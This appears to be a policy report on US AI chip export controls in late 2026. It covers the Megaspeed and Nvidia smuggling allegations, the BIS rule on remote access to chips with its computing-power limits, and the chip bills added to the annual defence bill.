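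The positions of hawks in Congress are harder to establish. The chip bills that Banks, Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts, Brian Mast and Bill Huizenga sponsored do not require American developers to test their models. In July 2025, Banks, Cotton and Ricketts voted with the 99 to 1 Senate majority to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. But Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, also voted to remove it, so the vote is weak evidence of what regulation the three would accept. A senator could also oppose a ban on state rules without wanting federal ones.

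Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has gone much further. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American AI ties with China. That September, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from deploying advanced AI systems that had not gone through a federal testing programme. In July 2026, the Republican Nathaniel Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and three other safety groups backed that bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Hawley and Moran are exceptions among Republicans, but they show that a hawk can support strong domestic rules.

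Democrats who want chip controls use the race argument too. Chuck Schumer, one of the two leaders to whom the safety groups addressed their September letter, said in a speech that month that denying China advanced chips was the "best tool we have to outcompete China". *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the speech and argues that the controls mainly protect American economic dominance.

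A hawk who accepts Alexander's estimate could support compulsory testing, because it would reduce the lead very little. Speed limits are harder for hawks to support because they work by giving up progress that hawks want to keep. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. In September, Amodei cited Bessent to support his own warning about a Chinese lead, and used that warning to set an upper limit on how far American companies should slow down.

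## The Nvidia scandal, the remote access rule and the defence bill, October to December 2026

On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. At the time, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were not yet part of the annual defence bill. Within five weeks, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three chip bills.

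### Megaspeed and the allegation against Alice Huang

Megaspeed is a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to 444's *Tavaly augusztusban lemondott vezetői posztjáról a kémkedéssel vádolt nő* (2026), a Hungarian news report citing the BBC. The former executive, Alice Huang, is not related to Jensen Huang. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

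Investigators and reporters suspected Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China. They also suspected it of letting Chinese companies use chips in its data centres over the internet, which many companies believed was legal at the time.

It was also unclear who controlled the company. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), which reproduces an Associated Press report, says Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. By November 2023, Alice Huang was no longer listed as a director, and a Singaporean businessman's company held her former shares. But Singapore's government identified her as chief executive and one of the company's controllers when describing an investigation it opened in February 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. C4ADS, a security research group in Washington, believes she still controls it in practice. American export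 rules treat a company differently if its parent has its headquarters in China, so a change of owner on paper can affect what the company may buy.

The spying claim remains an allegation. On 12 November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy. Beijing rejected the claim as unsubstantiated and warned Washington not to use the scandal to justify a technology blockade. Singapore's investigators suspected that Alice Huang had given inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, but found too little evidence of a crime. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her, but said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information. Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he had no idea she was a spy.

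The US government's handling of Megaspeed also mattered for export policy. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024. According to a Times report summarised by Lau and colleagues, its agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nvidia said it had stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that, 17 months later, the department had still not put the company on the Entity List.

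### From the election to the Entity List

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | The Times publishes the allegation |
| 3 November | Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress |
| 8 November | Huang acknowledges the affair, and Nvidia's board opens an investigation |
| 12 November | Huang resigns as chief executive |
| 15 November | BIS announces its rule on remote access |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect, and Brian Mast releases the H200 licensing records |
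| 23 November | Huang is back as chief executive, and BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |
| 1 to 3 December | Huang testifies to House leaders in private and then to the Senate in public |

The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would not take over until January, so the outgoing Congress still had to finish the defence bill.

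Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but it changed its mind after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Vance offered to let administration officials speak to the board and reassure it about Huang's return. The administration also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Five senior Democratic senators said Americans deserved to know why the president had intervened.

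The administration was divided. On CNBC on 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the Commerce Department's control of chip exports. He said that several agencies had been asking for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that the decision belonged to Howard Lutnick's department, according to Standart's Bulgarian news report *Скандалът Nvidia трещи! Нови разкрития*. Ten days later, BIS listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. The listing changed little for Nvidia, which had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, but other suppliers now also needed a licence.

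House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

A developer in Shanghai can send its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not explicitly say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented.

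Demand moved to places where companies could rent chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips may have gone on to China, but a Chinese company had less reason to smuggle chips if it could apparently rent them legally.

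Renting chips abroad is less useful to China than owning them, because the chips stay in a country where the US government has more influence and can press the operator to cut off a customer. But a model trained on rented chips is just as capable, and its developer can take it back to China. Both China hawks and AI safety advocates therefore had reasons to want limits on renting.

The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS clear authority to restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed it, but it did not become law. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule without the act.

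### What the November rule requires

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These foreign companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

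That is equal to about 758 H100s. The National Law Review article gives the equivalents for other chips:

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD's MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200, a Blackwell chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit for training frontier models. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s for V3, which is 2.7 times the limit. A developer that stayed below the limit could still do the same amount of computation, but it would take about 2.7 times as long.

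The limit is also low for a company of Megaspeed's size. $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips at $50,000 each. If all of them were at least as powerful as H100s and were in linked data centres, the operator would need a licence once Chinese customers had access to about 0.3 percent of them.

**Linked data centres.** If several data centres share work as a single system, BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies can use in all of them, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between buildings. For example, an operator might rent 400 H100s in Malaysia to one Chinese company and 400 in Thailand to another. If the two sites work as one, the total is 800 × 15,832 = 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence even though each customer's share is well below the limit.

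A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators. These chips would be much more useful for running finished models, which can work on separate groups of chips, than for training a large model.

**Customer checks.** A chip seller must get information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the problem. The rule also covers indirect arrangements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from another country that uses a data centre to train a model for a Chinese company.

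**Exceptions.** Chinese companies may use unlimited computing power for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports this to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese developer could therefore face fewer restrictions under this rule when renting in Virginia than in Malaysia, although American officials can supervise a data centre in Virginia more easily.

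Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends monthly reports. Holland & Knight also describes a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

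**The 90-day transition.** Data centres that already provided more than the permitted computing power had 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Johnson instead applies the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The law firms' reading is more likely to be right, since WilmerHale describes a separate 30-day period for shipments already on their way. Ninety days is short, given that Nvidia said its H200 licences took more than half a year and the data centres need an approved licence by the deadline, not just an application.

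The rule, as Johnson quotes it, aims to stop companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", which BIS now uses in place of "AI". This aim is close to what safety advocates want, because it concerns who can develop advanced models and not only whether an army will use them.

### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS's authority is clearest for new sales. The Export Control Reform Act lets it regulate exports based on how the buyer will use the goods, so it can require a licence for chips going to a particular kind of data centre.

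It is less clear for chips that have already arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia signs a new Chinese customer, the chips' location and owner stay the same, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" within Malaysia that needs authorisation. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licences issued during the 90-day transition would lift.

BIS's earlier advice also weakens its position, because BIS had reasoned that a company renting out computing power does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. An opponent in court could ask why BIS asked Congress for a new law if it already had the power.

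BIS also says that part of the restriction is not new. It now interprets the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule to include chips for a data centre where a Chinese company rents more than half of the computing power. It says the phrase always meant this, and tells companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review ridicules this as the discovery of a rule that nobody had noticed. BIS could reply that its earlier advice was about providing a service, while the 2023 rule was about shipping chips. But a company that relied on the advice could reasonably have thought it was following the law.

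The defence bill might settle much of this. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act now includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, with the support of Republican senator Dave McCormick. If Congress enacted them, BIS would have a firmer basis for its restrictions, depending on the exact wording.

### The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce it. The repeal removed the country tiers and the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful unpublished models.

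The new rule is stricter in one respect, because its limit is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, which was 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer. But the old allowance applied to chips delivered to any buyer in the middle tier, while the new limit applies only to computing power for companies from China and other embargoed countries. A data centre in Poland with no such customers now faces no limit under this rule on how many chips it can buy.

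This is close to the policy David Sacks wanted in May 2025, with strict controls on China and free sales to everyone else. The five countries are the main exception, because their own companies now need licences too.

Some of those countries will also have to cooperate. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia planned to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Singapore said it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to follow the rules that apply to them.

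### What Huang told Congress

Huang had long denied there was evidence of smuggling to China. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips, five months after the company cut off Megaspeed. He changed his position at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Tim Scott, the chairman.

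Huang continued to deny that Nvidia had knowingly taken part. In his written statement, he said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. This does not rule out diversion by customers Nvidia trusted at the time. Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang said he learned in 2024 of the government investigations into Megaspeed, but could not recall when he found out that Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

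Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to House members in private the day before. Mast said afterwards that Nvidia probably had export checks suited to a video game company, not to one whose chips mattered so much to national security. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), lawmakers also said Teter had contradicted Huang. These are the lawmakers' accounts of closed meetings.

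Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia would share information with the government. Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on national security and export controls. These changes could improve Nvidia's checks, but they also weakened its argument that Congress did not need to act, because Huang now agreed that smuggling was real and that industry needed government help to stop it.

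Huang also said that the most advanced chips should go to Americans first. Jim Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had fought his GAIN AI Act, which would have required something similar, and reminded Huang that he had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang replied that he did not recall saying so and did not know the details of the bill.

### The agreement of 3 December

Shortly before the hearing began, Scott approved putting the three bills in the defence package. Sources familiar with the negotiations told Eastland anonymously that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The sources said the bills had changed little, but some of the late changes matter.

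Besides the remote access provisions, the main question about the AI Overwatch Act is how long its ban on Blackwell chips would last. Lau and colleagues describe the November draft as a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland says the bill aims to block them for at least 18 months. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, but both descriptions could be accurate. The June version had no end date but let BIS change the technical limits after two years, and by July the sponsors had shortened a two-year period to 18 months. If the final text works the same way, the ban will continue unless officials loosen it, which they could do after 18 months.

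Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments over chipmaking machines. The bill would then direct the administration to apply American controls to machines from other countries. This sequence helps explain why reports disagreed about how much choice the allies would have.

An earlier draft would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Under the new text, they would need American permission. The change is a concession to the equipment makers, because officials could not have waived a complete ban. How much the bill restricts Chinese chipmakers will therefore depend partly on each administration's licensing policy.

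The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Companies might therefore be able to comply with regular stock checks, which would fall short of Warren's call to tag every exported chip.

The November drafts had also included provisions from a fourth measure, the BLADE Act, but Eastland's account of the agreement does not include it.

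### What remained on 4 December

The three bills were not yet law. The negotiators expected to release the defence bill within days. Both houses would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it.

Congress had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but this one had been in trouble since Democrats blocked the Senate debate in July. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* says leaders were reportedly considering attaching it to a government funding bill so that both would pass. The article also says some Democrats wanted to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, an unrelated dispute that could cost the bill votes.

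If this attempt had failed, the sponsors would have had to introduce all three bills again, because bills expire when a new Congress begins in January. The new Democratic majority would probably have supported them, but Trump could still have vetoed them.

Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, which made a veto over that part less likely. He had not necessarily accepted the other provisions, and he had just helped to restore the chief executive of the company they affected most. To carry out the measures, the administration would also have to write regulations, negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments and decide on licences. BIS would be responsible for much of this, only weeks after other agencies had written the remote access rule for it.

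### The scandal, the election and the campaign as causes

*Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, says lawmakers and analysts thought the scandal and the Democratic victories had given the bills new momentum. It adds that the White House's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies had helped stall earlier attempts. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly and co-founder of a group campaigning for stronger AI regulation and export controls, hoped the scandal would be "the final nail in the coffin" for supporters of chip sales.

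These people had reason to emphasise the scandal because it helped their case, but the three bills were well advanced before it began. By July, a House committee had approved versions of all three, and they were expected to be in the Senate's package. Without the earlier campaign, there would have been no agreed texts to attach to the defence bill in the few weeks after Huang resigned.

The scandal more plausibly explains why nobody removed the bills in the final negotiations. Negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage in 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. When negotiators made their decisions in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive was preparing to testify about a customer suspected of smuggling, and members who argued for the company's position risked having to defend him. The bills might still have survived without the scandal, because the White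 House had given technical advice on two of them and was no longer clearly opposed.

The election's effect is harder to identify. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker of the House, promised to work to keep the provisions in the bill. Opponents had less reason to delay, since they would face a Democratic Congress in January. But Mike Johnson, the outgoing Republican Speaker, also supported adding chip restrictions. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choices, but that concern is broad and does not show that they voted for export controls.

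Warren connected the two at the hearing. She said, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," and claimed that voters had demanded aggressive action. She then turned to Nvidia, "no matter your view of AI regulation generally". Scott began with the need to beat China in the AI race, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Warren and Scott had approved of the same three bills without agreeing on whether American developers should slow down.

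The executive branch's actions had a different mix of causes. Bessent's account suggests that other agencies had already wanted to list Megaspeed and that the scandal overcame the Commerce Department's resistance. Officials had probably been working on the remote access rule before 29 October, since it runs to 132 pages and National Law Review (2026) calls it "long-awaited". BIS's announcement says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. The scandal may have settled that dispute, or at least brought the release forward.

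Chris McGuire wanted Congress to vote on each of the three bills separately, to show that it was serious about the problem. Its leaders put the measures in the defence bill instead, which gave them a better chance of becoming law but meant that most members would never have to take a position on them individually.
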